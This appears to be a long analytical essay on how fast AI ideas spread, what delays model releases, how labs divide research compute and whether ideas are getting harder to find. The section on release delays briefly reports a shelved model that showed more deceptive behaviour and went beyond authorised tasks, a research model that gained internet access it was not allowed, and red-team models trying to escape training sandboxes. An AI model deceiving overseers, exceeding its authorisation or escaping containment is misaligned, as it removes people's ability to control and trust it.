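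Some components also spread quickly before 2012. In late 2006, during a public contest to predict film ratings for Netflix, Simon Funk published a blog post explaining his method, which described each viewer and each film by a short list of numbers and combined the two lists to predict a rating. Other teams were building on it within months. Murray (2016) notes that Netflix later adopted variants of this method and of a small neural network, but not the elaborate combination of methods that won the contest. Its engineers first had to adapt programs written for 100 million ratings to handle more than 5 billion. The date of deployment isn't clear, so the case is better evidence of fast spread among researchers than of a short delay before deployment. Still, the method spread with little computing power and no common codebase.

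A fair comparison would match components with components and new kinds of system with new kinds of system, and measure every delay between the same two stages. It would use ideas chosen before anyone knew which would succeed, and include recent ones that haven't been deployed yet. Nobody appears to have assembled such a sample. Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, are one of the few newer kinds of system old enough to include. Researchers described them in March 2015, and OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2, an early product built on them, in April 2022. That seven-year delay is much shorter than the one for neural networks, but much longer than the nine months for FlashAttention.

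### Secrecy is increasing again

If openness shortened the lag, recent secrecy should lengthen it. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) cites a Financial Times report of 1 April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made researchers get several approvals before publishing. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

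All of this comes from one newspaper report, which relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to Berkowitz. Some of the withheld work would not have affected adoption. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions withheld papers that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's.

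Broader figures also suggest that AI developers are sharing less of their work. In 2020, they released about as many notable AI models with open-source training code as with no training code, according to Stanford HAI. In 2025, they released 80 of 95 notable models without training code and only four with open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 but only six of the top 100 from 2024, although citation counts for recent papers can still change.

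Secrecy should make rivals wait longer for an idea, but the measured lag may not include the extra wait. Suppose a laboratory invents a technique in January and publishes it in July, and a rival releases a model that uses it the following March. The rival's model comes 14 months after the invention, but the recorded lag is eight months because it starts at publication.

The adoption dates show no clear slowdown since 2023. This is only weak evidence that openness is unimportant, because the recent techniques in the table come mostly from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which still publish their methods.

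### Which causes can the evidence separate?

Plentiful chips, free software and the common design all arrived within a few years, and each made the others more useful. They also shared a source of funding. Google and Meta paid for the two main software libraries, TensorFlow and PyTorch, so some of the apparent effect of open software is also an effect of spending. There are too few comparable adoption dates from before 2017 to separate the effects of these changes.

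Comparing laboratories at the same date avoids part of the problem. Upstage, which is far smaller than Google, released its model with Kimi Delta Attention as early as Moonshot, which invented the technique. This is weak evidence because it is only one case and the richest laboratories disclose the least. But it is consistent with the calculations for the trials, in which a laboratory needs enough computing power to test techniques at a useful size and gains little speed from having far more. Staff who bring know-how from previous employers could also help smaller laboratories keep up, and release dates can't separate this effect from that of published papers.

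The effects of computing power and openness may become easier to tell apart, because computing power is still growing fast while the leading companies publish less. If rivals start to take longer to catch up with new inventions, the extra computing power will not have made up for the lost openness. Outsiders can measure this only if the companies eventually say when they made their discoveries.

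## What delays remain between a trained model and its use?

After a developer trains a model, people must wait for its release, and firms and scientists then need time to work it into what they do. Extra chips directly shorten the wait when a shortage of computing power for serving users is delaying the release. They do much less to speed up safety testing or to change how potential users work.

### From the end of training to release

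GPT-4 is still the frontier model with the clearest record of the delay between training and release. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. In between, staff tested the model, attacked it to find weaknesses, and improved both the model and its safeguards, so part of the delay was further development.

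Testing may have become much shorter since GPT-4. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page, cites Financial Times sources who said the evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in 2025 took less than a week, compared with more than six months for GPT-4. This account is second-hand, and evaluation is only part of the time between training and release.

In 2026, developers began to hold back or restrict models because of what the models could do. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, and released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public about two months later, in June. Governments also caused some delay. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with approval customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

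OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classed it as OpenAI's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Selected customers got access from 3 September. According to OpenAI's release list, GPT-6 began reaching ChatGPT users worldwide on 7 October, although the GPT-6 family also includes cheaper models than Astra.

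OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it on 28 September and never released it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). Customers therefore got a new top model roughly two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on the intended date in October.

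The underlying techniques may have been delayed less. One day after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price. If the two models share most of their techniques, as the names suggest, those techniques reached users on time.

Developers also paused work before training was complete. In August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. In September, a research model got limited internet access it was not supposed to have, and the company stopped training its most capable models. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, that pause lasted 11 days, which fits the 1 October restart date in The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

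Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Six weeks is about a sixth of the eight and a half months that a rival typically takes to adopt a published technique, so a pause like this adds noticeably to the lag but still leaves it shorter than in earlier decades.

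Resources can speed up some of the safety work. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models constantly trying to break out of the sealed environments where it trains new ones, and during the autumn pause such teams found previously unknown flaws. More chips allow more of these attempts, but engineers still have to fix the flaws, and people have to decide whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders get it. The company accepts in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow down releases.

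Resources can also lengthen this stage, because they help produce more capable models, which need more checks. Astra needed special limits on who could use it for cybersecurity, which GPT-4 had not.

Competition pushes developers to keep the checks short. OpenAI says its training pause hurt it competitively, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It has proposed common standards, partly so that more cautious companies don't fall behind. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that differing views on safety could put OpenAI and Anthropic on different release schedules as both were preparing to go public.

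### When chips for serving users run short

A developer can finish and approve a model and still not have enough chips to offer it widely. Every answer takes computation, and a larger model generally needs more computation per word and more chip memory.

Suppose a developer serves all its users with 300,000 chips, and its new model takes three times as much chip time per answer. Those chips could handle only a third of the demand, so the developer would need another 600,000 to offer the new model to everyone on the same terms. Otherwise it would have to limit how much each customer can use, charge more, release the model to a few customers first, or train a smaller version.

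When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models. Subscribers to the most expensive plan got the model first, and those on the cheaper plan waited about a week for more chips to come online.

Models that are cheaper to run ease the shortage of chips. If OpenAI's prices roughly follow its costs, chips running GPT-6.1 Sol can produce about five times as much text as the same chips running Astra. A company can end a shortage within days if it can spare chips from elsewhere, but it may need a year or more if it has to build a data centre. Moving chips from research to customers leaves less compute for experiments on the next model, so a very popular release can slow down the one after it.

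### How quickly firms and scientists take up released models

Wide use takes years even when anyone can buy access on the day of release. The US Census Bureau surveys about 1.2 million firms in rotation, asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it to produce goods or services rose from about 4 per cent in September 2023 to about 9 per cent in mid-2025. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, so later figures are not comparable with earlier ones. Under the new wording, the share rose over about eight months from 18 per cent to 22 per cent by the summer of 2026.

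At that rate, about six percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI around the start of 2031. Adoption may well speed up before then. The survey also counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, so it probably understates the share of workers whose employers use AI. Still, nearly four years after the launch of ChatGPT, most firms said they weren't using AI. A shortage of chips at AI companies doesn't explain this, because firms without AI could have bought a subscription at any time.

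Scientists seem to have been slow to adopt foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that people can adapt to many tasks. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined 522,248 papers that cite one or more of 1,629 foundation models. It used a language model to classify each citation and corrected for that model's errors. It estimates that the share of all scientific papers that used or adapted a foundation model rose from 0.06 per cent in 2016 to 1.5 per cent in 2024.

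The models in these papers were also old, averaging 3.3 years in linguistics and chemistry and 6 years in physics. In 2024, nearly three-quarters of the models that scientists adopted had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of those that developers built had at least a billion. Trišović and colleagues suggest that larger models cost too much or are too hard to run. If so, the wait depends on the resources of university departments rather than those of AI companies. Part of the wait is the time that scientists take to finish and publish a paper.

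The 1.5 per cent covers only models that scientists used as part of their method. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) cites a survey in which 81 per cent of researchers reported using language models, but that figure includes help with writing and other everyday tasks. A scientist can start using a chatbot for editing within an afternoon, but building it into an experiment takes longer because the scientist has to check its errors and make sure that others can repeat the work.

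Trišović also used 62 language models and about 108,500 papers that cite them to measure how long each model's use in science took to peak. Use peaked after 4.0 years for models released in 2019 and after 1.5 years for those released in 2023. The time to peak was 27 per cent shorter with each later release year.

The earlier peak could mean that scientists adopt models faster, or that newer models replace old ones sooner. The data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 could not show a peak at four years, and the analysis leaves out models whose use was still rising. The trend held when Trišović varied the minimum age of the models, which makes it more credible. Even so, it is better evidence of faster switching between models than of faster adoption.

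### Why a faster stage moves the delay to the next one

AI tools can speed up part of a project without shortening the whole project by much. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time, and design, review, testing and release take the other 60 per cent. If coding becomes ten times faster, its share falls from 40 to 4 per cent of the original time. The project then takes 64 per cent as long as before, so total time falls by only 36 per cent. In general, if a stage takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster,

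new time ÷ old time = (1 − p) + p/s

Even instant coding would save only 40 per cent of the original total time. After the tenfold speed-up, coding is about 6 per cent of the remaining work, so doubling its speed again would save only another 3 per cent. Making the other stages a third faster would save far more.

The formula assumes that the other stages take no longer than before, but they can get slower if more work reaches them. If reviewers can check 50 code changes a week and programmers go from writing 45 a week to 90, the queue grows by 40 changes a week. After ten weeks, 400 changes are waiting, and a new one waits eight weeks for review.

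In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches finished software. They tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people whose AI use went undetected. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

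| Stage | Output with AI tools, as a multiple of output without them |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers made 180 per cent more commits but only 30 per cent more releases. If they spread the extra releases evenly, the average time between releases fell by 23 per cent. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, which included Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The new apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them, but the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use.

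To explain the losses between stages, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of output from the stage before and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work such as review. If human effort stays fixed and output from the earlier stage rises by a factor A, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

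[θA⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

where θ is the percentage gain at the next stage from 1 per cent more input. The powers of −3 and −1/3 follow from the elasticity of 0.25. Take θ = 0.5 as an illustration. Twice as much code then raises output at the next stage by 21 per cent, and ten times as much raises it by 26 per cent. Unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies code review at a medium-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year using AI. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

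At one company, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After removing the effects of company-wide changes, the researchers estimated that AI had raised output about 1.5-fold. They are more confident that output rose because of AI than they are of the size of the gain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The company also paid for unlimited use and had many new projects, so other companies would probably gain less. In code repositories created before 2022, the estimated gain was only 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

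Higher spending on AI tools produced more code, but review did not keep up. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merging.

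The company mostly solved this by reducing human review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. That figure would not capture slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more.

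AI developers' own open-source projects show a similar but weaker pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations. Humans consistently reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The review rate did fall clearly among people running fleets of agents, from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

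A software company can often approve a change unread because it can reverse a bad one later. Developers of frontier models have less room to do this, since a model can cause harm during training or within hours of release. OpenAI is adding checks, and in September its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

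If AI tools speed up the engineering but the checks take as long as before, the checks will make up more of the total delay. For example, if building takes six months and safety review takes one, review is a seventh of the total. If the building time halves, review becomes a quarter, and any further speed-up in building saves less time than the halving did.

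## What does more computing power buy in AI research?

AI developers spend most of their research computing power on experiments and only a small part on the training runs that produce released models. Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments in the same time. They also allow larger experiments, which matters for ideas that show little advantage in a small model. How much extra chips help without extra researchers depends on how far chips and researchers can replace each other, and the first attempt to measure this produced two opposite results.

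### How developers divide their research compute

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and only about a tenth of it went to final training runs for models it released or announced. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days. Even if the final runs cost twice as much as Epoch AI estimates, about four-fifths of the money went to other research and development.

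*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Two non-commercial laboratories have better records of their computing use. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts the chip-hours used to develop the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 3,534 training runs from the development of Moshi, a speech model that the laboratory Kyutai developed in nine months.

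| Developer | Period or model | Unit | Share used for final training runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Spending | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | Spending | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | Spending | 12.3% |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 | Chip-hours | 17.8% |
| Kyutai | Moshi | Chip-hours | Under 4% |

At the three companies, the rest includes not only experiments but also the computing power used to generate artificial training text and to train models that they never released. Even though the Olmo figure excludes text generation, trials and failed runs still took 82 per cent of the chip-hours. Spending also overstates how much calculation the experiments involve, because chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

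The share of computing power used for experiments may be rising. It was about 50 per cent for the Allen Institute's earlier models, which had fewer training stages. Each new stage needs its own trials, and trials took more than 90 per cent of the chip-hours in every post-training stage of Olmo 3. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, although GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

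To develop Moshi's fairly standard language model, Kyutai used about 6.5 times as much compute in total as the final run needed. For the main speech model, which had a new design, it used about 40 times as much. Most of the project's compute went on large trials, with 13 per cent of the runs using 89 per cent of it. This is only one project, but it suggests that a laboratory short of chips would find an unfamiliar design harder to develop than a familiar one.

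Companies that follow the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax spent a relatively high share of its research compute on final runs, which fits this idea, but the share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question. Still, both followers spent far more on other research compute than on final runs, and Epoch AI concludes that companies that borrow ideas still need to run experiments. Z.ai, for example, tested several published forms of attention for GLM-5.

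### Some ideas need scale

A scale-dependent innovation is a technique whose advantage grows with the amount of training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the progress in language models between 2012 and 2023 came from such techniques. It measures each technique by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the technique reduces the training compute needed to reach a given loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A gain of 2 means that half the compute is enough.

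They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and train the model again. Using a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, they obtained these gains:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
| --- | --- |
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position embeddings instead of the 2017 method | 1.44 |
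| The SwiGLU activation function instead of the older GeLU | 1.17 |
| A newer schedule for the size of parameter updates | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains from individual components can overstate their combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back at once, the individual results implied a combined gain of 3.55 for the modern versions, but the measured gain was 1.33. They attribute the difference to the parts of a modern model working well together, so that a single old part does more harm there than among other old parts.

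Next they compared how different designs improve with size. They trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) with up to 20.5 million. LSTMs, which carry a running memory of the text so far, were the standard language networks before the transformer. For each design, the best loss L at a given training compute C closely followed

L − 1.9 = B × C^(−α)

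where B is a constant and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α sets how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss. It was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for one with 2017-style components and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4. The advantage grows because the exponents differ. Ten times more compute for a transformer multiplies its advantage by 10^(α₁/α₂ − 1), where α₁ is the transformer's exponent and α₂ is the LSTM's. This factor is about 2.4 for the modern transformer and 2.1 for the older one. The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the components added since 2017 seem to give a roughly constant gain at any size.

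The other scale-dependent change is the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. An earlier rule, published by OpenAI researchers in 2020, put most of any extra compute into a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the benefit of switching to the Chinchilla rule, but did not test it. They calculated that the switch barely reduces the compute needed at 10¹⁹ operations but reduces it 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for a notable model in 2023.

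At that 2023 scale, they estimate a total gain of about 3,360 over the LSTM:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla rule) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated from their logarithms. The natural logarithms are about 5.9 and 1.3 for the two scale-dependent changes and 1.0 for "everything else", so the two changes make up 88 per cent of the total. "Everything else" includes a twofold gain from mixture-of-experts layers, taken from other studies.

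### How far beyond the experiments does this go?

The 88 per cent figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 scale is about 65,000 times larger, and Gundlach and colleagues trained no LSTM near that scale.

Small errors in the exponents therefore change the estimated total gain a great deal. If the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents is 25 per cent narrower or wider, while the curves still match the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in each case, so the claim that a few large changes mattered most is more reliable than any estimate of how much they achieved.

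Such extrapolations can mislead, as the history of the Chinchilla rule shows. Later researchers blamed the mistake in the 2020 rule partly on the small models it was based on, and partly on flawed methods, such as leaving some parameters out of the count and using a fixed-length warm-up phase. LSTMs might also do better with more tuning. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the field took years to learn how best to scale transformers, and they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs.

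Data could be a rival explanation, since none of these experiments compared training datasets. In September 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author concluded that pre-training progress had come mostly from better data, but warned that this didn't prove that work on the models mattered little. Epoch AI thinks that better data may explain most of the progress, and that a few scale-dependent changes may account for much of the measured efficiency gain.

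If Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, part of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas is the growing benefit of a few old ones. The efficiency of mixture-of-experts transformers rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM as their training compute grows, but doesn't rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats this pattern as weak evidence against projecting past algorithmic progress into the future.

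The two large changes also suggest different answers about how abundant compute affects discovery. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM was clear in runs that used less than half the computation AlexNet did in 2012. If someone had already thought of the transformer, a researcher of that time with two graphics cards could probably have seen that it was better, though more chips would have made the idea far more valuable. However, Gundlach and colleagues knew which settings make transformers train well, so the advantage would probably have been harder to see at the time.

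At 10¹⁹ operations, the Chinchilla rule performs about as well as the older rule, so a laboratory with too few chips for larger runs would have had little reason to switch. Larger runs could make the new rule both easier to notice and more valuable.

### How well can chips replace researchers?

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into an output. Let K be experimental compute, L the number of researchers and R the research effort they produce together. (Leave aside AI systems that do research themselves.) A common form is

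R = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where a, between 0 and 1, is the weight on compute. The value of ρ fixes the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ per cent. Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one holds back the whole.

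Take a = 0.5 and start with one unit of each input, so that R = 1. Then hire ten times as many researchers without adding chips. If σ = 2, then ρ = 0.5 and

R = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3

If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −1 and

R = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10) ≈ 1.8

In the second case, R can never exceed 2, however many people the laboratory hires.

| Change in inputs | R if σ = 0.5 | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
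| 10 times the researchers, same compute | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times the researchers, same compute | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10 times both | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With a = 0.5, both inputs have equal weight in the formula, so the table also applies to a laboratory that buys more chips without hiring. Ten times the chips would multiply its research effort by 1.8 to 4.3. But R measures effort, and more effort doesn't guarantee proportionally more progress.

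For small changes, the value of σ hardly matters. If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, 1 per cent more of an input raises R by 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of spending. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If compute made up the other two-thirds, 1 per cent more of it would add about 0.67 per cent to research effort.

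σ has also mattered little to past growth, because both inputs grew quickly and at fairly similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 3.3-fold annual growth in the stock of chips. If researchers grew 2.5-fold and experimental compute 3.3-fold, R would grow 2.9-fold with σ = 2 and 2.8-fold with σ = 0.5. The value of σ becomes important only when one input grows much faster than the other.

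### Two opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Their method relies on a consequence of the formula for R. If w is the wage and r the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will follow

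ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

so σ is the slope of a line through the data.

In the first version of the analysis, K is simply the amount of research compute, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. This makes chips and researchers strong substitutes. In the second version, what matters is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford:

E = x × K/T

T is the compute used to train its released models, and x is how many times smaller than a frontier model an experiment can be and still be good enough. If a thousandth of the size is enough, x is 1,000. This version gives σ = −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

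The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose. A single operation became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a larger share of their budgets on compute, as one would expect if compute and researchers are substitutes. But frontier models grew so fast that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages. The share of spending on these experiments rose anyway, which suggests that laboratories had no good replacement for them.

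The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, K/T never changes in their data, and the second version uses training compute to explain a ratio calculated from training compute. That version's very close fit is thus no evidence that it is right.

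The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training runs that year took only a tenth of the compute, which suggests that much of what the company called "training" was experimental.

The first version's main estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. σ falls to 1.49 when only the years from 2020 onwards are included, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ below 1 indicates complements rather than substitutes. Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

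### What experiment would decide?

The most direct test would be for a laboratory to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask the laboratory's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

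Doubling is a poor way to tell the possibilities apart, though. In the example with a = 0.5, twice the researchers would raise R by 46 per cent if σ = 2 and by 33 per cent if σ = 0.5, and few managers could judge their team's output precisely enough to tell the difference. Cutting a team's compute to a tenth would show a larger difference and need no extra chips. The team would keep about 43 per cent of its research effort if σ = 2 and 18 per cent if σ = 0.5.

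Such a trial at a single date would not settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, which is over whether useful experiments have to grow along with frontier models. If x stays fixed, the second version is right, because experiments must grow in step with the models. If x rises as fast as T, the first version is right, because experiments can stay the same size and E depends only on K.

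Laboratories could check this from their own records by comparing the results of small and large trials, and seeing whether the trial size needed for a good prediction has risen over time. The answer probably varies between techniques. The transformer components that Gundlach and colleagues tested seem to give about the same gain at every size, so a careful researcher could choose between them with few chips. The Chinchilla rule would be harder to identify this way because its advantage barely shows in small models. But the older rule rested partly on mistakes in method, so better small trials might still have pointed to the new one.

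## Are AI ideas getting harder to find?

AI ideas seem to be getting harder to find. OpenAI, the best-documented case, roughly tripled its research effort each year between 2022 and 2025, while AI training methods became more efficient at a fairly steady rate. Economists have found the same pattern in much older industries, although some doubt that a shortage of ideas explains it. Progress can stay fast as long as research effort keeps growing, so forecasts of AI progress depend a good deal on whether that growth continues.

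### Research productivity in older industries

The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They rely on an equation that Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on the other side of the debate, traces to the economist Paul Romer:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a technology keeps improving by the same percentage each year while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so their figure also reflects spending on equipment.

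The main example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, which means that research productivity halved roughly every ten years over about four decades. The paper also reports declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

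In the American economy as a whole, the number of people in research and development has risen more than twentyfold since 1930, while their productivity has fallen 41-fold, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. This implies that growth roughly halved. The country would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Shkliarevsky (2022) surveys the proposed causes in *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*. The simplest is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who co-wrote the 2020 paper) blames a growing "burden of knowledge", meaning that each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so training takes longer. Other explanations include ageing faculties and rigid hierarchies. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee think that most innovation now recombines existing ideas, and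 that people cannot process the possible combinations fast enough.

It is hard to tell which of these causes apply to AI. The burden of knowledge is probably lighter than in physics, because much of what a language-model researcher needs to know dates from after 2017. The easy discoveries may well be running out, but the Tencent trials are no evidence that the success rate has fallen. Few of the recent changes in those trials clearly improved the transformer, and the similar tests published in 2021 had much the same result.

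### Critics of the measure

Alexey Guzey, whose critique Shkliarevsky summarises, argues that a few industries can't represent all research. He also rejects total factor productivity, the usual economy-wide measure of innovation. This is the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital can't explain, so it also changes for reasons unrelated to new ideas.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. The choice of benchmark matters for AI because a technique that cuts the cost of training by a tenth saves $100,000 on a $1 million run and $10 million on a $100 million run, yet the two improvements are equal by Bloom and colleagues' measure. An idea that yields a given percentage improvement can therefore become much more valuable to a laboratory even as such ideas become harder to find.

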